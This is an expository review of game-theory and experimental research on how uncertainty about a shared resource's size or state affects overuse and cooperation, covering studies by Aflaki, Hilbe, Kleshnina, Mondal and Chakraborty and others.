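In *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025) used a gentler rule. Two players took units from a pool, which refilled if they took no more than half in total. If they took more than half but not all, they continued with what was left. The game ended when they asked for the whole pool or more, or after 20 rounds, a limit the players did not know about.

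Of the 83 pairs, 56 knew that the pool held 100 units. The other 27 knew only that it held between 80 and 120. They learned how much remained once they had taken more than half.

| | Known pool | Unknown pool |
|---|---|---|
| Units per player per round, up to the first depletion | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| Units per player per round, afterwards | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| Rounds up to the first depletion | 2.5 | 1.8 |
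| Rounds afterwards | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Two players who knew the pool's size could have taken 25 units each in every round. On average they took more, and pairs who didn't know the size took even more. Games also ended sooner when the size was unknown (p = 0.006). Whether the players were friends, acquaintances or strangers made no significant difference.

After the first depletion, players cut their take by 28 units if the pool's size had been unknown and by 20 if it had been known. The abstract describes the reduction as especially pronounced under uncertainty, but the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. As proportions, the reductions were nearly the same, at 71% and 67%.

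The cut also doesn't prove that players had become more careful. Two players who take 60 of 100 units have only 40 left to share. Some of the greediest pairs probably also dropped out of the comparison by emptying the pool at once, since only 19 of the 27 pairs with a pool of unknown size appear in the later figures, compared with 51 of the 56 other pairs.

The conditions also differed in pool size; the unknown pools held either 80 or 120 units, never 100. But size alone does not seem to explain the result, because before the first depletion, pairs with 80 units took more than pairs with 100 and about as much as pairs with 120.

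The incentives are a more serious weakness. The participants, students and alumni of Middlesex University in London, played for points with no monetary value, though some received course credit. If two players asked for more than the pool held, the researchers divided it in proportion to their requests instead of leaving both with nothing. A player who expected a greedy partner therefore had good reason to ask for a lot. The effect was in the same direction as in the request game, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much people would take if overuse cost them real money.

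### When unknown odds make users careful

In the theory so far, users know how likely each pool size is. Often nobody does, and this ambiguity could protect the resource. Daniel Ellsberg (1961) showed that people prefer a bet with known odds to an equivalent bet with unknown odds. In *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons* (2010; journal version 2013), Aflaki worked out how this ambiguity aversion affects the request game.

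Ordinary risk aversion lowers requests but does not reverse the earlier result that a wider range leads to larger ones. Five users who value their earnings in proportion to the fourth root of the amount request a total of 417 from a pool of 250 to 750, and 556 from a pool of 0 to 1,000. Risk-neutral users would request much more in both cases.

Ambiguity aversion can reverse it. Suppose the pool lies between 0 and some maximum, and the users know only that this maximum is somewhere from 600 to 1,400. The average pool is still 500. Five users who don't mind ambiguity weigh all the possible maximums equally and request 982, even more than the 833 they would request if they knew the maximum was 1,000. Extremely ambiguity-averse users plan for the worst case, a maximum of 600, and request

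5/6 × 600 = 500

If the maximum is 1,000, a request of 982 succeeds 2% of the time and a request of 500 succeeds half the time. The pessimists then do what is best for the group, without any agreement or punishment. The more ambiguous the maximum, the lower their worst case and the less they take. They could eventually take too little, but in this example even a worst-case maximum of 400 would leave them better off than users who know the true odds.

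Aflaki also shows that the effect of ordinary risk depends on how overuse damages the resource. If overuse wears the resource down slowly instead of destroying it at once, a wider range of possible sizes can lead users to take less. Bramoullé and Treich (2005), in *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?*, reach a similar result for pollution. In their model, polluters emit less under uncertainty because lower emissions reduce their risk. As a result, risk-averse polluters can end up better off than under certainty. Bramoullé and Treich therefore advise against introducing risk-sharing before there is an arrangement to limit pollution.

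### A test with unknown odds

*Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty* (Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter, 2022) reports a test of the prediction about ambiguity on 318 students at the University of Delaware. Groups of six claimed tokens from a shared account and earned nothing in a round if their combined claims exceeded the account's limit. Some groups knew that the limit was 100. Others knew that it was 50, 100 or 150 with equal probability, and the rest knew the three possible limits but not their probabilities. In some rounds, the players could exchange messages before claiming tokens.

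| Limit | Claim per player, no messages | Limit exceeded, no messages | Claim per player, messages | Limit exceeded, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5 | 23% | 16.3 | 5% |
| 50, 100 or 150, known odds | 19.5 | 62% | 17.0 | 45% |
| 50, 100 or 150, unknown odds | 18.2 | 55% | 15.3 | 36% |

Without messages, players claimed slightly less when they did not know the odds than when they did, as Aflaki predicts, but still more than players who knew the limit. The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference between known and unknown odds is statistically significant. How often groups exceeded the limit did not differ significantly between those two conditions.

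Ambiguity aversion does not seem to have caused the lower claims either. Before the game, the students chose between bets and sure payments, and their choices showed that 52% disliked unknown odds. These students did not claim less than the others when the odds were unknown.

The experiment is a weak test of Aflaki's theory, because players saw the limit after every round and could gradually work out the odds. Their claims rose over the rounds relative to those of players who knew the limit, so any caution the ambiguity produced may have worn off. Users of a real aquifer don't see the limit repeatedly, so they might stay cautious for longer.

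### Which result is more common

In experiments, uncertainty about the resource usually makes groups do worse. Mantilla reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2014 and found this for most kinds of uncertainty, including uncertainty about its size and how fast it regrows. In a 1997 experiment by Roch and Samuelson, for example, people harvested more when the growth rate varied over a wider range around the same average.

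Uncertainty about the number of users is the one robust exception. Au and Ngai (2003) found that people requested less when their group could have anywhere from three to seven members than when they knew it had five. An equal share of 500 tokens is 167 in a group of three but 71 in a group of seven, and Mantilla suggests that such a large difference discourages overoptimism.

The review is weaker evidence against Aflaki than against Bramoullé and Treich. Roughly three quarters of the studies gave participants a known range or known odds, so they did not test how people react to ambiguity. Mantilla mentions gradual damage as a theoretical possibility, but many of the experiments on resource size used the all-or-nothing rule, which favours large requests. Restraint under uncertainty is rare in the laboratory partly because few experiments have created the conditions in which theory predicts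 it.

Better information about the resource may help only if it is very precise. Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues suggest that learning the odds of each limit may not help unless scientists can identify the limit itself. The result is similar in the request game with five users and an average pool of 500. Narrowing the range from 1,000 to 500 raises the group's expected harvest only from 139 to 156. Narrowing it to 90 raises the expected harvest to 455, because each user then does best by keeping to a share of the amount certain to be there.

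## Cooperation with and without knowledge of the resource's state

In most of the request games, the size of the pool depended only on chance. Users of a pasture or fishery also change its condition by what they take. If they know that condition, they can respond to it as well as to one another's moves, but this does not always make them more cooperative.

In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) study this feedback with a stochastic game, a repeated game whose payoffs depend on a state that the players' moves can change. The simplest version has two players and two states. A player who cooperates incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit, which is b₁ in the rich state and b₂ in the poor state, with b₁ > b₂ > c. The next round is in the rich state if both players cooperated, and in the poor state otherwise. On Hardin's pasture, a round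 might represent a year, and the poor state might represent grass that has not recovered from overgrazing.

Defecting in this game can hurt the defector in two ways, because the other player may stop cooperating and the resource gets worse. Win-stay lose-shift, a rule under which a player cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round, shows how much the worse resource matters. Suppose both players use the rule, with b₁ = 2, b₂ = 1.2 and c = 1, and one player defects once before returning to it. Both players defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after that. The table gives the defector's earnings over these three rounds.

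| State | Cooperates throughout | Defects once |
|---|---|---|
| Always rich | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always poor | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Depends on the last round's moves | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Defecting does no harm to the defector if the state is always rich, and pays if it is always poor. When the state depends on the players' moves, it costs 0.8, because they have to resume cooperation in the poor state. In general, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium in a game with a fixed benefit b if b ≥ 2c. In the changing game the condition is

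2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c

which is easier to meet than the condition for either state alone.

### How strategies spread

An equilibrium shows that cooperation can last once everyone follows the rule, but not that a population would ever adopt it. Hilbe and colleagues therefore simulate a population of 100 players who learn by imitation. Everyone plays the game with everyone else, and then a randomly chosen learner compares earnings with a randomly chosen role model. The learner copies the role model's strategy with probability

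1 / (1 + e^(−β × (role model's earnings − learner's earnings)))

The strength of selection, β, is how much earnings influence whom players copy. If the role model earns 0.1 more per round than the learner, the learner copies with a probability of 73% when β is 10 and 52% when β is 1. When β is close to zero, the probability is about 50% whatever the two players earn. Occasionally, a player tries a random strategy instead of copying.

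With the payoffs in the table, the population in the changing game quickly reached almost full cooperation, while neither state alone produced much cooperation. Groups of four playing a public goods game gave the same result. In earlier models, by contrast, people considered only their present payoffs, and a changing environment could not save cooperators if they did worse than defectors in every state.

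Whether cooperation evolves depends on how the resource responds to the players' moves. If the last round's moves alone determine the next state, there are eight possible two-player games. Cooperation evolved only in the two games where joint cooperation leads to the rich state and joint defection leads to the poor state. The state that follows when just one player defects made little difference.

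The speed of the response also matters. In a game with four players and five states, Hilbe and colleagues set the multiplier on contributions at 1.6 after a round of full cooperation and varied how it fell when players defected.

| Multiplier in the next round | Cooperation | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if anyone defected | 90% | 0.54 |
| Lower by 0.15 for each defector | 77% | 0.46 |
| 1 only if all four defected | 68% | 0.40 |
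| Always 1.6 | 15% | 0.09 |

Players earned the most when the resource was most fragile and the least when they could not damage it. A single defection does the most harm when it ruins the next round for everyone, so fewer players defect.

### Two kinds of population

Players can see the state in the two-state game above, but they could also infer it by remembering the last round, because the rich state always follows joint cooperation and the poor state follows any other outcome. Seeing the state can matter only if the next state also depends on the current state or on chance.

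*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compares populations that do and do not know the resource's state. All players remember both moves of the last round, which has four possible outcomes. A player who doesn't know the state chooses whether to cooperate or defect after each outcome, which gives 2⁴ = 16 strategies. A player who knows the state makes this choice separately for each of the two states, which gives 2⁸ = 256 strategies. Players make the opposite of their intended move 1% of the time.

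The "value of information" is the cooperation rate in the population that knows the state minus the rate in the one that doesn't. Kleshnina and colleagues call a negative value a "benefit of ignorance". In their two main examples, b₁ is 1.8, b₂ is 1.3 and c is 1, so when both players cooperate, each earns 0.8 in the rich state and 0.3 in the poor one.

### A poor state that lasts one round

In the first example, any defection in the rich state leads to the poor state, and the resource recovers after one round whatever the players do. The table compares plain win-stay lose-shift with a variant that uses knowledge of the state, in the case where a player defects once and then returns to the rule. Under the variant, a player in the rich state cooperates only if both cooperated in the last round, and a player in the poor state cooperates again if both defected.

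| Round | Plain rule | Defector earns | Variant | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rich: one defects | 1.8 | rich: one defects | 1.8 |
| 2 | poor: both defect | 0 | poor: both defect | 0 |
| 3 | rich: both cooperate | 0.8 | rich: both defect | 0 |
| 4 | rich: both cooperate | 0.8 | poor: both cooperate | 0.3 |
| Total | | 3.4 | | 2.1 |

A player who cooperates throughout earns 3.2, so defecting earns more under the plain rule. The defector gets b₁ over the first two rounds instead of 2(b₁ − c). The rule is therefore stable only if b₁ is at least 2c, but here b₁ is 1.8 and 2c is 2.

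The variant deters defection by making the punishment longer. Players who remember only one round cannot tell a first round of joint defection from a second, but they can if they know the resource's state. After a joint defection, the punishment lasts one more round if the resource is rich and ends if it is poor. Without knowing the state, players would need to remember two rounds to do this.

A different temptation comes closer to breaking the variant. In round 4, one player could refuse to resume cooperation and take advantage of the other. Kleshnina and colleagues work out the consequences step by step. The player who refuses earns 1.3 at once, then 0 while both defect in the rich state, then 0.3 when they finally cooperate in the poor state, or 1.6 in all. Resuming on time brings 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.9. The variant is therefore stable if

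(b₂ − c) + 2(b₁ − c) ≥ b₂ + (b₂ − c), which gives 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c

Here the left side is 2.3 and the right side is 2, so the condition holds. In the simulations, populations consistently learned to cooperate when they knew the resource's state and mostly defected when they didn't.

### A poor state that lasts until someone cooperates

The second example is the same except that a poor resource stays poor until at least one player cooperates. Plain win-stay lose-shift now works without knowledge of the state. A player who defects in the rich state earns 1.8, then 0 while both defect in the poor state, then 0.3 because the resource is still poor when they resume cooperation. The total of 2.1 is less than the 2.4 from cooperating for three rounds. The condition is again 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, because the slower recovery adds a penalty that the players in the first example had to impose themselves.

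The next table shows what a newcomer would earn per round among players who all use plain win-stay lose-shift, calculated from Kleshnina and colleagues' formulas for very rare mistakes.

| Newcomer's strategy | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always defect | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Cooperate only after joint cooperation | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Cooperate only after joint defection | 0.87 | 0.70 |

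In the first example, the newcomer in the last row earns more than the residents, so others copy its strategy and cooperation breaks down. In the second, all three less cooperative newcomers earn clearly less than the residents.

Both kinds of population mostly cooperate in the second example, but the one that doesn't know the state cooperates more. Any change to a strategy that ignores the state affects behaviour in both states. A player who knows the state can change a single response in one state, which may almost never affect play. One common variant differs from win-stay lose-shift only in how a player acts in the rich state after defecting against a cooperator in the poor state. Among players who follow win-stay lose-shift, this situation arises only if somebody slips again before the group has recovered from an earlier slip.

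Such variants earn almost the same payoff as win-stay lose-shift, so selection does not remove them and they can spread by chance. Some are less stable, and when these become common, defectors occasionally take over the population. The extra strategies therefore weaken cooperation even though players gain little by adopting them. This differs from the caution that Aflaki attributes to ambiguity aversion, since players in this model don't hold back because they fear the worst.

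In this example, not knowing the resource's state increases cooperation only when selection is strong enough and cooperation in the rich state is valuable enough. This benefit can disappear when the rate of mistakes or the weight on future rounds changes. The largest increase is about 9 percentage points.

### All 64 games without chance

Kleshnina and colleagues then examined every two-state game in which the current state and the two moves fully determine the next state. The next state can be rich or poor after each of six situations (either state with zero, one or two cooperators), so there are 2⁶ = 64 such games.

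Under very weak selection, when people copy one another almost regardless of earnings, knowing the resource's state makes no difference to cooperation in 32 games, raises it in 16 and lowers it in 16. The last two numbers are equal because swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each game in which knowledge raises cooperation into one in which it lowers cooperation by the same amount. This symmetry holds only because payoffs hardly matter, so the even split is weak evidence of how knowledge affects people who care what they earn.

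Knowledge of the state helps in the 16 games where more states persist after joint cooperation than after joint defection, and it hurts in the 16 games where fewer do. In the first example, the rich state persists after joint cooperation and neither state persists after joint defection, so knowledge helps. In the second, the poor state also persists after joint defection, so the two counts are equal, and the benefit of ignorance vanishes under very weak selection.

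When earnings influence imitation more strongly, the symmetry no longer holds. Knowledge still makes no difference in 21 games, either because the players end up in one state for good or because the last round's moves reveal the state, but it helps in a clear majority of the others. With strong selection and a high benefit in the rich state, ignorance helps in only six games, and in four of these the gain is at most 2 percentage points.

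Ignorance has a sizeable benefit in two cases, the second example and a close variant of it, where the benefit reaches 13 points. In the variant, the rich state survives if both players defect but not if only one does, which seems unlikely for a real pasture.

The totals are a poor guide to how often knowledge would help in practice, because many of the other games are just as odd. In 48 of the 64 games, an additional cooperator can make the next state worse. Knowledge never matters in nine of the remaining 16, and the other seven include both worked examples. Ignorance can help in three of those seven, by at most 9, 2 and 0.1 percentage points.

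### A resource that may recover slowly

Chance makes the next state harder to predict. In another game that Kleshnina and colleagues study, any defection leads to the poor state. Joint cooperation keeps a rich resource rich, but restores a poor one only with probability q. If q is 0.2, a poor resource takes an average of five rounds of joint cooperation to recover.

Win-stay lose-shift remains an equilibrium here with the same payoffs as before. A player who refuses to cooperate in the poor state gains 1.3 at once but delays the recovery by two rounds, each worth 0.8 in the long run, and so loses 1.6 however slow the recovery is. At q = 0.2 and with strong selection, players who don't know the state use win-stay lose-shift almost all of the time.

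Players who know the state can adopt a more demanding strategy, "ambitious" win-stay lose-shift. After joint cooperation, players using it cooperate again only if the resource is rich. If it is still poor, they treat the result as a failure and defect. Against an ordinary win-stay lose-shift player, an ambitious player gains 1.3 in a round where the other loses 1. But two ambitious players alternate between cooperating and defecting in the poor state, so they take nine rounds on average to restore the resource instead of five.

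The ambitious version tends to displace the ordinary one, and less cooperative strategies can then invade. Populations that know the resource's state therefore spend some of the time playing the strategy of always defecting. In this case, players do better if they can't see that their restraint hasn't worked yet, because they keep restraining themselves.

The advantage depends on how quickly the resource recovers. When recovery is more likely, knowledge of the state tends to help under strong selection. Under very weak selection, ignorance raises cooperation by

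3q(1 − q) / (64(1 + q))

which is above zero for every q between 0 and 1. But even at its maximum, when q is about 0.41, it is only 0.8 percentage points.

In the same game with slightly higher benefits (1.9 and 1.4), Hilbe and colleagues found that players who knew the state earned the most at an intermediate q. Players lose more by defecting when the resource recovers slowly. But if it hardly ever recovers, they are in effect stuck in the poor state, where the benefit is too low to support cooperation.

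Kleshnina and colleagues also checked 46,656 games in which each of the six probabilities could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Knowledge of the state helped in most of them, and where ignorance helped, the gain was often small. In a separate survey of games with a single chance event, ignorance was most often notably beneficial when joint cooperation kept the resource rich and joint defection left it poor. Many renewable resources behave this way, so ignorance may help more often in nature than it did in the surveys.

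### From two players and two states to a real commons

In these models, players who don't know the state still see every move the other player makes. Lobster fishers who share a bay may be in a similar position. Kleshnina and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which players know the state but cannot respond to past moves, and cooperation did not evolve in either of the main examples. The crews in Tarui and colleagues' model see the stock but not one another's catches, yet they can cooperate. Their plan would not be possible in a model with only two states and a one-round memory. If the crews could not see the stock either, they would have no evidence of cheating.

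In a two-player game, a single defection can turn a rich resource into a poor one, which one fishing boat among a thousand could not do. Hilbe and colleagues' four-player results suggest that cooperation is harder to sustain when one person's overuse barely affects the resource. They also note that a real environment may deteriorate only after several rounds of defection, which a model can represent with additional states. Kleshnina and colleagues found that small changes to the rules could also reverse the effect of knowing the resource's state in games with more than two players, so the two-player results may not hold for larger groups.

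The model's uninformed players never work out the resource's state from their payoffs, but real users probably would. Someone whose partner cooperates earns 0.8 in the rich state and 0.3 in the poor one, and could infer the state from that difference. A fisher, for example, would probably notice if their nets kept coming up half empty.

These results do not give an authority a good reason to hide estimates of the stock. In the first example, populations mostly failed to cooperate without knowledge of the state, while in the second, knowledge lowered cooperation by at most 9 percentage points. An authority would also need to know which example its fishery resembled, and the two differ only in what happens when both players defect in the poor state. The value of information also measures only how often people cooperate, not what they earn or how much of the resource survives.

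Kleshnina and colleagues compare populations in which everyone knows the state with populations in which nobody does. In practice, some may know more than others, as when one crew has better sonar than another. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, by Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), gives some idea of the effects of unequal information, although the information concerns past moves in a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs. Two simulated players learn by trial and error which move pays best. When both respond to the same player's last move, cooperation repeatedly emerges, breaks down and recovers. At one fairly strong level of temptation to defect, they cooperate about 25% of the time, compared with 15% when each responds to its own last move.

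Players can also act on a partly faulty perception of the resource's state, as in *Noisy information channel mediated prevention of the tragedy of the commons* (2024).

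## Misreading the state of the resource

Users may also observe the state of a resource but sometimes misread it, as when a skipper reading sonar mistakes a depleted stock for a healthy one. In *Noisy information channel mediated prevention of the tragedy of the commons*, Mondal and Chakraborty add such mistakes to the two-state game that Kleshnina and colleagues studied, and find that the mistakes can raise cooperation.

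The payoffs are those of Hilbe and colleagues' example: cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2 if the resource is rich and 1.2 if it is poor. Two cooperators therefore earn 1 each in a rich round and 0.2 each in a poor one. Any defection turns a rich resource poor, and joint cooperation keeps it rich or restores it. Mondal and Chakraborty compare three ways in which a poor resource can recover:

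- Joint recovery: it recovers only if both players cooperate.
- Assisted recovery: it recovers if at least one player cooperates.
- Automatic recovery: it recovers after one round whatever the players do.

Under automatic recovery, two defectors ruin a rich resource but cannot stop a poor one from recovering. Mondal and Chakraborty justify this seemingly odd assumption by how living resources grow. A population near its natural limit hardly grows, so overuse soon reduces it, whereas a partly depleted one may grow fast enough to recover despite overuse. Joint recovery suits a resource that barely regrows on its own.

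Each player has one rule for the rich state and one for the poor state, and follows the rule for the state they think they are in. They misread a rich resource with probability n₁ and a poor one with probability n₂. The chance that a player cooperates is then

- in the rich state: (1 − n₁) × (chance under the rich rule) + n₁ × (chance under the poor rule)
- in the poor state: (1 − n₂) × (chance under the poor rule) + n₂ × (chance under the rich rule)

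For example, if n₂ is 20%, players who mean to cooperate only when the resource is rich will also cooperate in 20% of poor rounds. The two players misread the resource independently, but both see every move correctly. One move in a thousand is a slip. The game has no last round, and 100 players imitate one another as in the earlier simulations, starting from a population that always defects.

### Who benefits from misreading

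Misreading the state of the resource makes little difference when players can respond to both players' moves in the last round. They can then use win-stay lose-shift, which recovers from slips. If they use it in both states, misreading the state does not change what they do.

The results are very different for reactive strategies, which respond only to the other player's last move. There are 16 of these strategies when the response can differ between states.

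| Recovery | Cooperation with accurate readings | Effect of 50% misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | low | rises sharply |
| Assisted | substantial | falls |
| Automatic | low | rises sharply |

In the simulations with equal error rates, noisy perception reduces cooperation under assisted recovery, although the paper's discussion describes it as increasing cooperation under all three patterns.

When n₁ and n₂ are equal, an error rate of 50% is the worst possible. Players who are wrong 90% of the time do exactly as well as players who are wrong 10% of the time, because a population can adapt to the errors by swapping its two rules.

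Misreading helps most reliably under joint recovery, where it clearly benefits reactive players even when players move in turn instead of simultaneously. Under the other two patterns, players who take turns already cooperate a good deal when they read the resource accurately, and the paper's appendix gives conflicting accounts of the effect of misreading.

### How misreading produces forgiveness

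Two reactive strategies are the most common ones wherever cooperation thrives. Both use tit-for-tat in one state and always cooperate in the other:

- Strict when rich: play tit-for-tat if the resource looks rich, and always cooperate if it looks poor.
- Strict when poor: always cooperate if the resource looks rich, and play tit-for-tat if it looks poor.

Players with either strategy always cooperate in response to cooperation. After a defection, they retaliate or forgive depending on how the resource looks to them. If they misread the resource 50% of the time, this choice is random, and both strategies become a tit-for-tat that forgives half of all defections.

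Suppose Ann and Ben both play this way and Ann slips. Ben forgives her half the time. If he retaliates, she forgives him half the time, and so on. A slip therefore leads to one further defection on average (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1). Two ordinary tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating until one of them slipped again.

When players read the resource's state accurately, each of the two strategies has a weakness in most of the games. The table gives earnings per round, calculated for very rare slips. For comparison, players who keep a resource rich by cooperating earn 1.

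| Recovery | Strict when rich, accurate readings | Strict when poor, accurate readings | Either strategy, 50% misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | a constant defector earns 1.20 | the players themselves average 0.30 | a constant defector earns 0.60 |
| Assisted | a player who defects only when the resource is rich earns 1.10 | a constant defector earns 0 | a constant defector earns 0.73 |
| Automatic | a player who defects only when the resource is rich earns 1.10 | a constant defector earns 1.00 | a constant defector earns 0.80 |

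Under joint recovery, a constant defector keeps the resource poor permanently. Strict-when-rich players always forgive in that state, so the defector earns 1.2 every round. Strict-when-poor players give a defector nothing, but they cannot recover from their own slips. One slip makes the resource poor and leaves them taking turns to defect, which never restores it. They spend about a quarter of the time both cooperating, half alternating and a quarter both defecting. Unconditional cooperators do recover from slips and earn about 1 among themselves, so they can take over. Constant defectors can then exploit them.

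Assisted recovery removes this problem even when players read the resource accurately. When strict-when-poor players take turns defecting, one of them is always cooperating, which is enough to restore the resource. Both then cooperate again because the resource looks rich. A constant defector still earns nothing, so players who read the resource accurately can already forgive slips and deter defectors. Misreading only makes them more lenient toward defectors, which probably explains why it lowers cooperation in this game.

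### How much misreading is enough

Under joint recovery, only mistakes about a poor resource affect the two strategies. The resource is rich only after both players have cooperated, and both strategies then call for cooperation whichever state the player sees. In the simulations, too, n₁ hardly affects whether the population cooperates.

A constant defector always faces a poor resource. Strict-when-rich players forgive when they read it correctly, and strict-when-poor players forgive when they misread it. The defector therefore earns

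- 1.2 × (1 − n₂) against strict-when-rich players
- 1.2 × n₂ against strict-when-poor players

Since these players earn about 1 among themselves, defection fails against both strategies if n₂ is between 1/6 and 5/6. In the simulations, Mondal and Chakraborty report cooperation for n₂ between about 1/5 and 4/5. They attribute the small difference between the two ranges to the other strategies in the population.

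One stable strategy is not enough to keep defectors out. At an n₂ of 10%, for instance, a defector would earn only 0.12 against strict-when-poor players. But as long as everyone cooperates, strict-when-rich players earn practically the same as strict-when-poor players, so they can spread by chance. Defectors can then invade, because they earn 1.08 against strict-when-rich players.

Players who forgive half of all defections also cannot directly displace a population of constant defectors, because they would keep helping players who give nothing back. Ordinary tit-for-tat players lose almost nothing to defectors and gain a little from one another, so they can establish themselves first. The forgiving players then do better than tit-for-tat because they recover from mistakes. Mondal and Chakraborty could reproduce most of their results with just five strategies (constant defection, unconditional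 cooperation, tit-for-tat in both states, and the two mixed ones), but not without tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation.

Forgiveness has its limits. When Mondal and Chakraborty raised the rate of slips from one in 100,000 moves to one in ten, cooperation declined.

### Would a coin do as well?

The main simulations allow only pure strategies, which prescribe either cooperation or defection in each situation, so a reactive player can forgive at random only by misreading the resource. If players could choose to forgive some defections, they might not need the noise.

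Suppose a player ignores the resource and forgives a fraction f of all defections. Under joint recovery, a constant defector earns 1.2f against such players, so defection fails if f is below 5/6. Two such players also recover from slips if f is not too close to zero. A player who reads the resource perfectly and tosses a coin after each defection would behave exactly like one with 50% misreading. This suggests that noise helps players who have no other way to forgive at random, which is consistent with its small effect on players who can use win-stay lose-shift.

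However, noise may make random forgiveness easier for a population to discover, even when the noise isn't needed to keep cooperation stable. At 50% misreading, two of the 16 pure strategies become the half-forgiving strategy, so one in eight new strategies is half-forgiving. If new players picked each probability of cooperating at random, few would both return cooperation almost every time and forgive at a suitable rate.

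### Why 50% noise is not the same as no information

A reading that is wrong half of the time gives no information about the state of the resource. Under joint recovery, players with such readings still cooperate, but reactive players with no readings do not.

A player who gets no reading of the resource's state has to use the same rule in both states, which leaves only four pure reactive strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its opposite. None of the four supports cooperation for long, since tit-for-tat cannot recover from slips and unconditional cooperation cannot deter defectors. With 50% misreading, a player still learns nothing about the resource, but the reading changes at random from round to round, so the player can use it to decide when to forgive.

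In Mondal and Chakraborty's simulations, everyone always believes the resource is rich if n₁ is 0 and n₂ is 1, and always believes it is poor if n₁ is 1 and n₂ is 0. These readings are as uninformative as those at 50% noise, though they never vary. Populations near these two extremes defect under all three patterns of recovery.

What people do when a reading fails therefore matters. Mondal and Chakraborty consider players who lose a fraction e of their readings and then guess, with equal chances of guessing rich or poor. Their effective error rate is

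n × (1 − e) + e/2

If players lose more than a third of their readings and the rest are accurate, the error rate exceeds 1/6, so cooperation under joint recovery becomes possible. If they lose all their readings, the error rate is 50%. But players who assumed the resource was rich whenever a reading failed would end up always believing it was rich, and would stop cooperating.

### Using little of the available information

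Mondal and Chakraborty also describe their results in terms of information theory. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a player's reading reveals about the true state. If the resource is rich for a fraction a of the time and players read it as rich for a fraction s of the time, it is

H(s) − a × H(n₁) − (1 − a) × H(n₂)

where H(z) = −z log₂ z − (1 − z) log₂(1 − z) is the uncertainty about an event with probability z. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that the same error rates would allow under any mix of rich and poor rounds.

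If players misread each state 10% of the time, the capacity is 0.53 bits per reading, and they receive all of it when the resource is rich half of the time. When it is rich 99% of the time, they receive only 0.025 bits, or 5% of the capacity, because most readings confirm what they could have guessed.

In the simulations with reactive players, cooperation was high in populations that used little of the capacity. Mondal and Chakraborty suggest that players who use little information often misjudge the state, and so play tit-for-tat often enough to keep defectors out.

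The example also suggests that low use of the capacity may be a result of cooperation instead of its cause, because cooperation keeps the resource rich and leaves players with little to learn. Low use isn't a reliable sign of cooperation either. Under automatic recovery, constant defectors see the resource alternate between rich and poor, and with equal error rates they use the full capacity. Under joint recovery, they keep it poor almost permanently and use even less of the capacity than cooperators do. Mondal and Chakraborty's finding is about averages over all the strategies a population passes through, and cannot hold for each strategy separately. A lack of information is also not enough to produce cooperation, since players who always believe the resource is rich learn nothing and defect.

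### A resource that changes gradually

A fish stock can also be slightly or severely depleted. *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics* (Patra, Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) models a resource whose level ranges from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). Each player's reading scatters around the true level, and the player considers the resource depleted if the reading is below a cut-off. Players can harvest at a low rate that lets the resource grow or at a high rate that shrinks it.

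The model is a Bayesian game: each player knows how the resource looks to them but not how it looks to the others, so they weigh the possibilities by their probabilities. The payoffs favor a high harvest for players who think the resource is full enough and a low harvest for those who think it is depleted, and in the long run all players harvest accordingly.

The share of low harvesters is then the share of players who think the resource is depleted. Let θ be the growth that a low harvester allows, relative to the damage that a high harvester does. The resource grows if

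share who think it is depleted > 1/(1 + θ)

As the resource recovers, fewer people think it is depleted, so harvesting increases again. With accurate readings, the resource settles exactly at the cut-off. Noise weakens this correction because people's harvests depend less on the true state. The table shows the level at which the resource settles with a cut-off of 0.5, calculated from the model's equations. The noise is the standard deviation of the readings before the model limits them to between 0 and 1.

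| Noise | Final level, θ = 2 | Final level, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

With extreme noise, the share of people who think the resource is depleted equals the cut-off, whatever the true state. The resource then recovers fully if

θ > (1 − cut-off)/cut-off

and disappears if θ is lower. The critical value is 1 for a cut-off of 0.5, 4 for a cut-off of 0.2 and 0.25 for a cut-off of 0.8. People who are quick to call a resource depleted are therefore much safer when they cannot see it well. Losing readings altogether has the same effect as extreme noise if people who lose a reading treat every level of the resource as equally likely.

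In the model, accurate readings already prevent extinction, since the resource settles at the cut-off. The abstract nevertheless states that noisy information can be effective in preventing it. More noise can turn a partly depleted resource into a full one, but it can also destroy a resource that accurate readings would have saved. An authority would have to know θ and the cut-off before using noise to benefit the resource.

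Noise also works differently here than in the two-state game because players don't respond to each other's past moves, so there are no slips to forgive. Patra and colleagues assume that people prefer a low harvest as soon as they believe the resource is depleted, even if everyone else is overharvesting. That assumption removes much of the conflict in Hardin's pasture, where a herder gains by adding an animal however bad the grazing is.

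### Learning how a partner behaves

Players may also be uncertain about one another's strategies. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, study the same two-state game, with its three patterns of recovery, but assume that everyone sees the state correctly. A player using Bayesian tit-for-tat tries to estimate four probabilities: how likely the partner is to cooperate after a cooperation and after a defection, in each state.

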